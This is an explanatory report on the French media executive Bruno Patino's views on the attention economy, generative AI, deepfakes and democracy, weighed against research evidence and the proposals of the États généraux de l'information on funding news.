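# Bruno Patino on generative AI, misinformation and democracy

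## Who is Bruno Patino, and what did he argue before ChatGPT?

Bruno Patino is a French journalist, essayist and media executive. He runs Arte France, the French half of the Franco-German public broadcaster Arte, and he reached a wide audience in 2019 with *La Civilisation du poisson rouge* ("The Goldfish Civilisation"), a short book on how digital platforms capture people's time. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has extended his criticism to generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request after training on large collections of existing material. Before ChatGPT, he worried about machines that mostly sorted and spread what people had made.

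### From Le Monde to Arte

Patino worked for the Le Monde group from 1999 to 2008 and managed its digital subsidiary and the magazine *Télérama*, according to Series Mania's *Bruno Patino*, a speaker's biography. In Le Nouvel Esprit public's *Le métavers, ou l'autre monde* (2022), a French podcast discussion from June 2022, he described the arrival of text-message news alerts during those years. The supplier warned him to send no more than one a week, and to agree on this with Le Monde's competitors, because readers would find more intrusive. By 2019, Patino says, the average was 46 a day. On the same podcast, he called himself a technophile who had spent more than twenty years building digital tools for the media. He therefore criticises an industry whose methods he used himself, including the daily competition for clicks.

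He then directed the public radio station France Culture (2008–2010) and oversaw programmes and digital development at France Télévisions, the main public television group (2010–2015). From 2007 to 2020 he also headed the journalism school at Sciences Po, the Paris political studies institute. Arte France made him its editorial director in 2015. Its supervisory board then chose him to chair the management board from 5 July 2020, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Nomination de Bruno Patino à la présidence du directoire d'ARTE France* (2020).

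He still holds that post. *Ecole nationale supérieure de la photographie* (2026), published by the trade newsletter Satellifacts on 4 November 2026, gave his title as "président du directoire d'Arte France" and reported that he now also chairs the board of the national photography school. In January 2021 Patino also became president of Arte GEIE, the separate Franco-German body in Strasbourg. Heike Hempel of the German broadcaster ZDF succeeded him on 1 January 2025 and he became vice-president, as the press notice *Changement à la tête d'ARTE G.E.I.E* (2024) had announced.

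Patino's job at Arte is relevant to his views. He told a parliamentary inquiry that Arte can hardly do live television or studio talk because it broadcasts in two languages, so it has specialised in documentaries and other long forms (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 61*, 2026). When he praises slow, immersive, publicly funded programmes, he is praising the kind Arte makes. Arte also has 36 million subscribers on social media, and he accepts that a broadcaster that stayed off those networks would lose a major way to reach both young and old.

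### How the attention economy works

The attention economy is a business model in which platforms earn money by holding users' time and selling it to advertisers. It rests on an idea from 1971, when the economist Herbert Simon observed that plentiful information makes attention scarce. The management scholar Antoine Masingue describes the rest of the mechanism in a review of Patino's 2019 book, *Sommes-nous tous condamnés à devenir des poissons rouges ?*, though he credits Simon's remark to Gary Becker.

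A search engine or social network charges its users nothing and collects data on who they are and what they do, an exchange Patino sums up in English as "service for data". The company turns the data into profiles and sells advertisers access to the profiles they want, a model that Masingue traces to Google in 2000. Revenue under this model depends on how long users stay, because the longer they stay, the more advertisements they see and the more data they leave to improve later targeting. Patino calls this second half of his formula "data for time".

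Social media platforms have billions of users, too many for staff to choose by hand what each one sees, so an algorithm, a set of mechanical rules, orders the content. Patino sees nothing mysterious in the algorithm, which its owners design to bring in the most advertising revenue. People click by reflex on posts that shock or anger them, and often share them before reading them. Those clicks and shares cause the algorithm to show the posts to more people, some of whom also click. Outrage can therefore spread even if no one at the company likes it.

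Platforms also use psychology to lengthen each visit. Masingue lists four techniques that Patino describes. Rewards at random intervals keep people checking, as in B. F. Skinner's conditioning experiments. An unfinished sequence bothers people until they complete it, which is how a television series holds its viewers. People tired of deciding will let a system decide for them, and Netflix relies on this when it starts the next episode automatically. A task that is neither too easy nor too hard, as in the game Candy Crush, absorbs players and makes them lose track of their surroundings. Patino calls the result an "economy of fatigue", in which services that save people time make money from the time saved and end up taking more time than they saved.

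The French Digital Council, an official advisory body, gave much the same account as Patino in its 2022 *Votre attention s'il vous plaît*. It said most platforms depend on data collection and targeted advertising, so they compete to maximise screen time. Patino's history of how this came about is less reliable. On Le Nouvel Esprit public, he placed the turning point between 2006 and 2008, when, he said, Google and Facebook went public and needed revenue, the smartphone made connection permanent, and social networks appeared. But Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. The iPhone did arrive in 2007, and that date probably matters most to his argument, because smartphones gave companies many more hours to compete for.

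### The goldfish and the arena

The title of the 2019 book comes from a talk. At a seminar for European media professionals, a Google presenter announced that a goldfish can hold its attention for eight seconds and that the millennial generation manages nine. Patino said on the podcast in 2022 that he had never verified these figures, so they deserve no weight as evidence. He was struck by the presenter's enthusiasm. Nine seconds was a challenge for the engineers, who had to send a new signal at least that often to win the user back. Some reviewers took the numbers more seriously. For example, *Récidive. 1938 de Michaël Foessel / La civilisation du poisson rouge* (Popovic, 2020) presented the nine seconds as a measurement by Google.

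Marc-Olivier Padis, one of the podcast's panellists, objected that young people happily follow very long podcasts and videos. Patino agreed, and added that the average viewing time of YouTube videos kept rising. He said he was not claiming that people had become stupid, only that a business model was pushing them towards something they did not want. This answer defends his argument but weakens the goldfish comparison in his title. Another passage on goldfish, among the extracts Schmitt (2019) chose for the newspaper *Les Echos*, supports his argument better. It draws on a French goldfish association, according to which the fish naturally lives in groups for twenty to thirty years, but the bowl stunts it, shortens its life and destroys its sociability. This is much closer to what Patino believes about platforms, because the harm comes from the bowl.

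Patino's main claim in *La civilización de la memoria de pez* (2020), the Spanish edition of the book, is that the economic regime the internet giants chose is to blame for false news and hysterical public debate. He rejects the common explanations that technology made these problems inevitable and that societies have lost their cultural bearings. Patino had shared the hope of activists such as John Perry Barlow, who told governments to keep out in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", and he had believed that truth would beat falsehood if both circulated freely. He came to think that keeping regulators out had let commerce in with no barrier. The book is gloomy, but it ends with a call to fight because the companies' choice can be reversed.

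The political damage follows from the ranking of content. *Petit poisson (rouge) deviendra grand…*, by the librarian Syren (2024), quotes the book's phrase that the agora, the public square where citizens deliberate, has become an arena. Common discussion breaks up into individual stories, sensationalism is rewarded, and people endlessly challenge expertise. Masingue's review explains how this happens. Plausible content does as well as verified content, because checking does not help a post spread. Search engines and feeds offer people what suits their existing beliefs, which the activist Eli Pariser named the "filter bubble". People give more weight to what they have seen a hundred times than to what they have seen once, so repetition is worth paying for. Lobbies can exploit this by circulating pseudo-expertise against scientific warnings, and the attention economy then turns into an "economy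 of doubt".

*Tempête dans le bocal* ("Storm in the Fishbowl"), published in January 2022, extended the argument from individual habits to political power. In it, Patino calls rule by emotion "émocratie", a blend of "emotion" and "democracy". According to the podcast's host, Philippe Meyer, Patino argues that algorithms promote whatever makes the most digital noise, and that emotions flood public space at the expense of reason, truth and trust.

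In the conversation that followed, Patino was more measured than his coinage suggested. He said that only 3 to 5 per cent of social media accounts do harm through disinformation or harassment, depending on how one counts, and that most of what people post is harmless or sociable. He saw the problem in what people get to see. As an example, he said that twelve people were behind 60 to 70 per cent of the anti-vaccine messages that reached 59 million users, and that most of their followers had found them through the algorithm's suggestions. The figure comes from a 2021 study by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Facebook disputed it, saying the twelve accounted for about 0.05 per cent of views of vaccine-related content on its service. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study's is a share of anti-vaccine posts in a sample and Facebook's is a share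 of all views on the subject. Still, the example is much weaker evidence of runaway amplification than Patino made it sound.

Patino had a good reply, though, to the social media companies' claim that they merely deliver the post. He said this postman delivers some letters a thousand times more than others, and to people they were never addressed to. He called social networks a distorting mirror of society.

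### Correcting the machine, governing the monsters, building the alternative

Patino's first remedies, proposed in 2019, were modest: a right to disconnect, schools without screens, a right to inspect algorithms, and public social networks. Masingue thought these insufficient and hard to put into practice, and thought the book passed too quickly over the benefits of networked technology. Syren found it odd that Patino, a former head of a journalism school, recommended abstinence while teachers, journalists and librarians were building up media education.

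By 2022 Patino sorted the solutions under three headings: correct the machine, govern the monsters, and build the alternative. Regulating algorithms mattered most to him because he saw problems with regulating messages or users instead. The same message can mean different things in different cultures. He described a test in which Facebook's offices judged a picture of a smiling Californian girl with the thought "let's kill all men". Staff in New York saw it as a joke, while staff in Uganda wanted to ban it. Platforms can also regulate users, as they did when they expelled Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol, but apart from robots it is very hard to say who should be removed. Patino argued that platforms accept both kinds of rule because both are based on the idea that the evil comes from outside. They resist any rule on how messages spread because their profits depend on that spread.

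Patino preferred what he called algorithmic responsibility to full transparency, because few people could understand the code. He compared it to food, where a manufacturer may keep its recipe secret but the public must know the ingredients and the effects on health. For a social network, this would mean measuring how far its algorithm polarises debate and spreads the most extreme posts. He also thought users should have several algorithms to choose from. He wanted a "discovery" one that would show him things he had never seen, though he admitted that it would hold people's attention less well than more cat videos. Meyer's summary of the books adds a demand to hold the platforms' leaders to account. This fits his other arguments, because if business decisions cause the harm, the people who made them are responsible.

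Patino welcomed two European laws then nearing completion. The Digital Services Act gives platforms duties over the content and risks they carry. The Digital Markets Act limits the power of the largest platforms, for instance by requiring messaging services to work with one another. He compared the aim to the change that first let mobile customers keep their number when they switched operator.

Patino discusses the third remedy, building an alternative, most fully in a podcast interview from about the same time with Ethan Zuckerman, an American scholar who designs small, user-controlled social networks and whom he portrays in the 2022 book. In Reimagining the Internet's *Internet of Goldfish with Bruno Patino*, Patino compares the accumulation of user data to that of capital in the industrial age. Past a certain scale, a company can derive knowledge from the data that no newcomer can match.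 Giving people ownership of their own data would help privacy but would not reduce that advantage, because one person's data is worth very little. He asks instead whether other companies and associations should be allowed to use the accumulated data, and whether the law should treat it as a private, common or public good.

Patino was frank about the obstacles to public broadcasters building a better alternative to platforms such as Facebook. The French state, he said, was content for them to go digital but almost afraid of letting them handle user data, and senior officials had told him that "Facebook has won." He thought this view rested on the false idea that a network needs billions of users to be worth having. He cited Dutch public channels that had together built a simple social messaging service, and he hoped for many small networks able to communicate with one another, perhaps including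 a large public one. He was optimistic about regulation but much less so about money, and he did not want the state to become the new centre. He partly conceded the weakness of this idea, which is that public media companies are not technology companies and that an algorithm not designed to hook people starts at a disadvantage against one that is.

### The diagnosis on the eve of ChatGPT

In mid-2022, Patino thought democracy suffered from the way a handful of companies distributed speech. They ranked messages to earn advertising revenue, which favoured the most impulsive and tribal ones. He also worried about conversations that outsiders could not see. He said the Yellow Vests, the French protest movement of 2018, were active on Facebook from about May of that year, but the first press article on them appeared in November because journalists were not in the private groups. He expected virtual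 worlds to make this worse.

Artificial intelligence had a small part in his argument. In 2019 he called it a magic word for data and formulas that let a machine learn to recognise, analyse and explain. His description did not include producing things. He listed provocative messages written by robots among the things that fill a phone screen, and Popovic's review highlights an "empire of the false" in which robots supply 40 per cent of the favourable responses to an advertisement. But he mostly treated these fakes as more material for the algorithms to amplify.

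Generative AI created a different problem, one of supply. It produces synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video made by software, at very little cost. Some of it consists of deepfakes, which show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Deepfakes had existed since 2017, but making a good one used to take some skill. Rules on how platforms rank posts do not settle what happens when machines write a large share of them. Patino took up that question in his next book, *Submersion*, in 2023.

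## How does he think generative AI threatens shared information?

Shared information is the facts that citizens hold in common and can argue from. Before ChatGPT, Patino blamed its fragmentation on how platforms rank posts. His next two books deal more with the posts themselves. *Submersion* (October 2023) is about how much content there is, and *Le Temps de l'obsolescence humaine* ("The Time of Human Obsolescence", March 2026) is partly about how much of that content machines now make.

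### The flood

The title *Submersion* extends the fishbowl image of Patino's earlier books to a flood. According to Syren, one of the problems he raises, familiar to librarians, is that people struggle to choose when they are offered too much. They then need a trusted third party to help them, but the old ones have lost their legitimacy and must rebuild it. On this view, citizens can become disoriented even if no one lies to them. The argument therefore extends easily to generative AI, which adds to the volume of content even when everything it produces is accurate.

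Patino's answer in 2023 was mostly personal. He recommended withdrawing, lying on the grass and emptying the mind, to "quitter le simulacre pour retrouver le rêve" (leave the simulacrum and find the dream again). A simulacrum is a copy that takes the place of what it imitates. He also wrote that societies had worked hard to train engineers and would now have to train philosophers. Syren found little new material in the book and no new solution in its last twenty pages, and regretted that Patino never drew on his own professional responsibilities. The complaint is fair, because switching off a phone protects one person's attention but doesn't give the public more facts in common, and the head of a broadcaster could say a good deal about how to supply them.

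Syren also recalls a remark by the journalist Xavier de La Porte that water is an old metaphor for networks, and adds that the internet is a technology, not a natural ocean. This is awkward for Patino because nobody chooses a flood, whereas he had argued in 2019 that companies chose the system that does the damage.

### One world, with true and false mixed together

In his 2026 book, *Le temps de l'obsolescence humaine*, Patino calls the period since ChatGPT one of "imbrication", or interweaving, in which machine-made and human-made content and thought mix. According to Urteaga's (2026) review of the same title, Patino argues that platforms, algorithms and AI agents constantly blend the recorded with the invented in everything they offer, and he denies that a false world has grown up beside the true one. He compares the result to a kaleidoscope. If he is right, fact-checking gets harder,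 because checkers can't simply reject a true story that has an invented picture. They have to separate what is true from what is invented.

*Journalisme, mission impossible* (Bremme, 2026) describes an AI-generated image from the 2026 Iran war that suggested Iran was hiding weapons in schools. A strike then destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, and the Iranian authorities illustrated the real bombing with AI-generated pictures. Someone who correctly showed that these pictures were synthetic might still have left people believing that the strike never happened.

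Patino's second point is that, because anyone can now stage what they imagine, a generated image is neither true nor false and expresses the mood of the person who asked for it. An earlier example from American politics is a picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat, which spread widely after Hurricane Helene in October 2024. When people pointed out that it was synthetic, Amy Kremer, a Republican official from Georgia who had shared it, replied that she did not know where it came from and that it did not matter, because it stood for what people were going through. French parties have used images in a similar way. In *Artificial Elections* (2024), the research group AI Forensics found 51 uses of generated imagery in French campaigns that year, none of them labelled.

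As Urteaga reports it, though, Patino's point is too broad. Bremme also describes an AI-generated video, circulated by accounts linked to the Iranian government, of a Bahraini skyscraper supposedly hit by an Iranian strike. Whatever mood its makers were in, the video falsely showed that a particular building had been hit. Even Kremer's puppy first passed as a news photograph and became a symbol only after people had exposed it as fake. Patino describes a common use of synthetic images but, at least in Urteaga's summary, treats it as the only one.

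He also warns that malicious users of AI can push truth to the edge of public debate. 朝日新聞GLOBE＋'s *ナルシシズムをあおるAI、横行する「本物っぽいもの」 文明の大転換期の警鐘* (2026), a review for Japanese readers, says he considers the spread of things that only seem genuine the greatest danger of the present phase. According to the review, this matters to him because he thinks people feel solidarity only when they face the same reality. It also says that Patino uses AI a great deal himself and still blames the business model more than the technology. In September 2026 he added that AIs isolate people by constantly keeping them company, as Nicolle (2026) reported in *les IA nous isolent en nous accompagnant tout le temps*.

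Patino's argument combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: deepfakes may deceive the public, the volume of synthetic content may drown out reliable news, and general doubt may let people dismiss what is real.

### Do deepfakes deceive voters?

Patino says that people struggle to tell synthetic content from authentic content, and the evidence supports him. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers and found that participants judged correctly about 55 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Generators have improved since then.

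But a fake that passes for real may still do no more harm than an ordinary lie. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in a study first released in 2021, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. They presented Americans with invented scandals about a politician as deepfake video, as audio or as text. The videos convinced nearly half of those who saw them, but the text and audio versions did about as well, which suggests that the deception came mostly from the false story rather than its format.

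Counts of AI-made disinformation in the 2024 elections were also lower than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined the magazine *Wired*'s database of political uses of AI. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For the rest, they judged that someone without AI could have made similar content at little cost, for instance by editing a real clip or giving it a false caption. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections, though Meta has an interest in a low number.

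The case that worried people most came from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. His party lost. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that nobody can show that the recording decided the result, although many commentators concluded that it did. The public already had little trust in institutions, and politicians had been spreading similar stories without AI.

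Simon and Altay (2025) make the sceptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of existing research. They argue that persuading voters is difficult in any medium, and that producing content more cheaply does little to change this because people's attention was already the scarce resource. People who consume a lot of misinformation also tend to agree with it already. Simon and Altay worry that alarm about AI distracts from older threats to democracy, such as politicians who lie.

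Their argument is convincing about 2024 but weaker as a forecast, and they concede this with the "yet" in their title. A count of viral fakes includes only those somebody noticed, so it misses the best ones and most of those sent in private messages. Convincing video with sound was also much harder to make in 2024 than it is now. The examples from the Iran war suggest that governments now use synthetic images routinely, though they do not show how many people believed the images.

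In *IA générative et démocratie*, a June 2026 study for the Council of Europe, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) take a wider view, drawing on research in communication, journalism and law. They count disinformation among the risks, alongside the use of synthetic content to intimidate and manipulate voters. Intimidation is easy to overlook in an argument about deception, but a deepfake can humiliate a candidate even if nobody believes it. They also see benefits, such as translation that brings political information to groups who rarely get it. Their main conclusion is that safe technology is not enough, because its effects depend on institutions and on who controls the infrastructure. They say generative AI can amplify, among other things, the spread of synthetic disinformation on existing social networks. If that is the main route, Patino's older argument about how platforms distribute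 posts still covers much of the danger.

### Does volume drown reliable news?

According to Urteaga, Patino illustrates the scale of AI-generated content by writing that synthetic music accounts for more than a quarter of new releases on Spotify. Spotify does not seem to have published such a figure, but Deezer, a French competitor, said in September 2025 that 28 per cent of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated. Patino or his source may have confused the two services.

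The figure is now too low for Deezer. The company reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks make up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, Deezer classed up to 85 per cent of those streams as fraudulent, mostly because bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If that rate still applies, people listening to AI music account for between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams.

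The comparison is a little unfair to Patino, because uploads are all new while streams include older music. Luminate, which compiles American music data, attributes about three quarters of listening to music more than eighteen months old. If Deezer's users behave similarly, AI tracks would have roughly 4 to 12 per cent of the streams of recent music, or under 2 per cent excluding fraudulent streams. That is still a tiny audience for half of the uploads.

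The gap exists because uploading a track costs almost nothing and needs no one's approval, while each stream takes several minutes of a listener's day. Listeners don't gain more hours in the day when the number of songs doubles. They mostly return to artists they know or play what is on a playlist, so a track outside both can stay in the catalogue forever without being played.

Written material shows a similar pattern. The marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector in 2025 and estimated that AI had generated about half of the newest ones. In a companion study of articles that appeared in Google's search results, the share was about 14 per cent. Detectors make mistakes, so neither figure is exact, but the difference between them is large.

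Older research on false news in France also partly supports the sceptics. Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the reach of "fake news" and online disinformation in Europe*, found that most false news sites reached less than 1 per cent of the French online population in a month, while *Le Figaro* reached 22 per cent. But on Facebook, one unreliable French outlet drew more than 11 million interactions a month, about five times as many as established news brands. So a small outlet can reach a large audience if a platform's ranking favours it, as Patino has argued since 2019.

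This is also his best reply on music. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so their small audience is partly the result of the company's decision and may reveal little about listeners' taste. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos in 2025, 97 per cent of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to sort three tracks correctly into human and synthetic. A service that recommended AI music freely, perhaps because it paid lower royalties on it, might well find listeners for it. Deezer's figures therefore show that a platform can limit the audience for AI music, but not what happens on a platform that doesn't try to.

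Another difference between news and music supports Patino's argument. An article that no one reads may still reach the public through a machine, whereas an unheard song does no harm. The glossary in Bremme's magazine lists "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with text so that AI systems absorb it and repeat it in their answers. This hardly depends on how many people read the text. Still, the claim that volume alone drowns out reliable news looks wrong as it stands, because synthetic content needs a recommendation system, a search engine or a chatbot to reach people.

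### Does general doubt let people dismiss what is real?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the "liar's dividend" in 2018. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. Donald Trump did something close to this in August 2024, when he claimed that a real photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit airport was AI-generated. The idea of a liar's dividend fits Patino's 2026 book best, because it doesn't require any particular fake to deceive people or reach a large audience. People only have to believe, as he does, that true and false are hard to tell apart.

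An early experiment supports him. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 British people versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. Two were short clips that hid the fakery, and one was the full video, which reveals it. The deceptive clips did not make people more likely to believe the video, but they left over a third of viewers unsure what to believe, compared with a little over a quarter of those who saw the full video. Those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media. In 2024, Turing Institute researchers noticed similar confusion among some users about whether genuine political content was AI-made.

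In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, participants learned of a real scandal, and some also saw the politician's false denial. The denial won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but largely failed when participants could watch a video.

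This protection may not last, since Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing synthetic video. More recent events are mildly encouraging. After the deaths of Renée Good and Alex Pretti during protests in Minneapolis against the US immigration agency ICE, bystanders' videos contradicted the official accounts. Bremme reports that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the investigative group Bellingcat used these videos to reconstruct events frame by frame. The footage held up because several people had filmed and newsrooms had the staff to compare their videos. A single clip that nobody checked would be much easier to dismiss. Patino's trusted third party from *Submersion* therefore matters more here than anywhere else in his argument.

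The way Patino makes his case also carries a risk. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people spot fakes, and made them more likely to disbelieve real videos. Patino's bestselling essay, which tells readers that the real and the invented have become a kaleidoscope, could well have the same effect.

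## What does he say about the economics of news, and what remedies has he backed?

Newsrooms need money to pay the journalists who compare videos frame by frame. Patino's books deal mainly with how platforms earn money. The most detailed plan he has backed for funding news is an official one, which he presented as chair of a five-member committee.

### The committee and its report

Emmanuel Macron promised a national consultation on news during his 2022 presidential campaign and launched it in October 2023 as the États généraux de l'information. An independent steering committee ran it. The first chair was Bruno Lasserre, a former head of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. He left in January 2024 and Patino replaced him. The other members were Christophe Deloire of Reporters Without Borders, who died in June 2024, Nathalie Collin of the postal group La Poste, the economist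 Anne Perrot, and Camille François of Columbia University.

The committee of the États généraux de l'information delivered its report, *Protéger et développer le droit à l'information*, on 12 September 2024, after 174 expert hearings, 22 local events and a panel of 100 citizens chosen by lot. The report contains 15 proposals, six of them for Europe, and two recommendations to the news industry.

The committee describes the proposals as its members' collective work, so they are not simply Patino's opinions, but some are close to what he had already said in his own name. He had wanted users to be able to choose their algorithms since at least 2022, and the committee proposed a right to do so. It also borrowed a phrase from Ethan Zuckerman, whom Patino had portrayed in his 2022 book. The committee warns in its introduction that the real "s'imbrique" (interweaves) with the false, and Patino later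 built his 2026 book around the same word.

Patino and Perrot discussed the report with the National Assembly's culture committee for an hour and a half on 26 March 2025. The Assembly made no written record of what they said, so its *Audition de M. Bruno Patino* (2025) refers readers to a video.

### Why news loses money

The États généraux de l'information start with advertising revenue. French media took 65 per cent of it in 2012, or €7.3 billion. By 2022 they took 40 per cent, or €6.1 billion, and digital platforms took half. These figures imply that the whole market grew from about €11 billion to €15 billion. The committee expected the media's advertising revenue to fall further, to €5.3 billion by 2030. Elsewhere it puts the loss at about 50 per cent in ten years, but its own totals show a fall of 16 per cent.

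The press is doing worse than the media as a whole. In a report of 8 July 2026, Senators Lafon, Evren and Robert cite a forecast that its advertising revenue will fall from €1.8 billion in 2022 to €1.2 billion in 2030. Readers are unlikely to fill the gap. In a 2024 Reuters Institute survey that the committee quotes, 67 per cent of French respondents said they would not consider paying anything for news. Producing news cost about €2.4 billion in 2023, mostly in journalists' pay.

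The committee argues for public help by treating news as a public good. One person can read an article without leaving less of it for anyone else, and the article also benefits people who never read it. If a newspaper exposes a corrupt mayor, every resident gains, but only the readers pay. Publishers can't charge everyone who benefits, so a market left alone will produce less good reporting than the public needs.

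This is a sound argument for some subsidy, but it doesn't show who should get the money. Lafon and colleagues found that France's criteria for press aid do little to distinguish careful journalism from poorer work.

### Who would pay

The committee's main financial proposal was a compulsory levy on platforms' digital advertising revenue. In Zuckerman's phrase, "what divides" (targeted advertising) would finance "what unites" (a public space supplied with professional reporting). France already had a digital services tax, which it expected to replace with an international tax under negotiation at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The committee wanted the levy to begin when the digital services tax ended, so that platforms would not pay twice.

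That timing was a weakness because the OECD talks stalled and the United States disowned the agreement in January 2025, which left the levy without a start date. The committee had also suggested a Californian bill as a possible model, but California's legislators had shelved it in August 2024 after Google agreed to contribute to a news fund instead.

Until the levy began, taxpayers would pay. The state would reduce the social charges that news organisations owe on journalists with permanent contracts, and would fund work against disinformation. The committee wanted AI tools to improve journalists' work rather than compete with it. The reduction in charges is probably the best-designed measure for generative AI, because a subsidy tied to jobs gives nothing to a site that publishes machine-written articles without employing anyone.

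The committee also made a gentler proposal, to add a "democratic responsibility" to the social and environmental reporting that large companies already do. Advertisers above a certain size would disclose how much they spend with news media compared with platforms and other outlets. The state would have to disclose its spending, but for companies the committee relied on the good publicity that generous spending on news media would bring, which it called "name and praise". That may persuade a bank with a reputation to protect, but a small retailer that finds customers cheaply through Instagram has little reason to change.

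The committee also wanted more competition in the software that sells online advertisements. When someone opens a news page, automated services auction the advertising space in a fraction of a second. Some store the advertisements, some offer the space for sale, and others run the auction. According to the committee, Google and Facebook had gradually taken over these functions, so publishers could no longer shop around and the intermediaries kept a growing share of the price. It proposed extending two rules of the EU's Digital Markets Act to these services, so that the companies could not favour their own services and would have to let rivals connect to them. Publishers' extra revenue would come out of the intermediaries' margins, at little cost to taxpayers.

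This diagnosis gained support in September 2025, when the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services. The Commission used ordinary competition law and took more than four years, which also supports the committee's preference for rules that apply in advance.

### Opening the feed

The États généraux de l'information propose three levels of choice over algorithms. At the lowest level, each platform would offer users several ways of ranking and moderating posts. EU law already requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but the committee noted that most supply a plain chronological list, which few people are likely to want. The next level is add-on software such as Tournesol, which lets users rate videos and recommends the ones its community values. At the highest level, outside companies could place their own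 software between a platform and its users. A newspaper could then rank a reader's Facebook feed by its own editorial judgement.

Platforms would have to open their systems, and the outside providers would need to find their own income. Finding income is harder because, as Patino conceded in 2022, algorithms like theirs hold people's attention less well. The committee recognised that decentralised networks had attracted few people, and concluded that the choice must exist inside the big networks. This would make switching easier, but it wouldn't fund a better algorithm.

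Another proposal would stop the largest platforms from hiding or delisting recognised news sites. The committee compared it to France's 1947 Bichet law, which guaranteed newspapers a place in kiosks. Such a rule might matter because platforms can block news, as Meta did on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law. A levy on advertising would be harder to avoid this way, because a platform would owe it whether or not it carried news.

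The difficulty is deciding which media count as news. Only media with a recognised label would benefit, and labels are unpopular in France. In a December 2025 exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Liberté de la presse*, the Ecologist MP Sophie Taillé-Polian objected to letting experts decide which media are good or bad. She would rather give journalists more rights against their owners.

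The committee wanted Europe to prepare a second version of the Digital Services Act, partly because generative AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce. But it advised against making platforms responsible, like publishers, for what people post, which it thought would create problems that were probably impossible to resolve.

### Schools first

Media education is the first of the 15 proposals. Pupils would learn to weigh evidence within their existing subjects, with no extra hours. Pupils aged about 12 to 15 would also have media lessons as part of civic education, which gets at most 18 hours a year in total. The education ministry would set up a team to run the programme and would measure the results by 2027. Pupils would also get access to a range of newspapers and magazines through their school accounts. The committee did not set a cost, but the state would pay most of it.

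For adults, the committee proposed "pre-bunking", or showing people how disinformation works before they meet it. Universities, employers and public services would take part, using real cases from Viginum, the French agency that detects foreign digital interference. The committee wisely warned that a badly designed programme could backfire. In experiments, warnings about deepfakes made people distrust genuine videos.

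### What AI answers do to news income

AI companies train models on news articles, often without paying for them. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to publishers. It found, among other things, that Google had used their content for its chatbot Bard without telling them.

The second use may cost publishers more. When someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's vote in parliament, the service can search the web, read several articles and write a summary. If the summary is good enough, the person opens none of the articles. The publishers, who paid for the reporting, lose advertising revenue and a chance to sell a subscription.

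American data suggest that this is happening. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits. Google criticised the method. The comparison has a weakness, because summaries tend to appear for questions that a few sentences can answer, and some of those searches would have ended without a click anyway.

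Traffic figures are consistent with this. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute published data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search to news sites had fallen by about a third worldwide in a year. News executives expected a further drop of more than 40 per cent over three years. Changes in Google's ranking and the move to video probably explain some of the fall. France was also a special case in 2025, because Google had not yet introduced its AI summaries there. But Lafon and colleagues report that 12 per cent of French people already used chatbots daily for news that year.

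The answers can also be wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading sources, in 31 per cent and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent.

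These broadcasters compete with AI services for the public's attention, which is a reason for some caution. More importantly, they collected the answers in May and June 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. But better answers would not help publishers' finances, because a reader who can rely on the summary has even less need of the article.

The États généraux de l'information anticipated this problem in their second recommendation to the industry. Since 2019, French press publishers have had a "neighbouring right", a claim to payment when platforms display their content. The committee described this as an economy of links. It expected AI to bring an economy of contribution, in which publishers earn money when an article helps produce an answer, even if nobody sees the article. It advised publishers to set up a common body that could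 hold data from platforms, check that they respect payment agreements and prepare for a collective licence.

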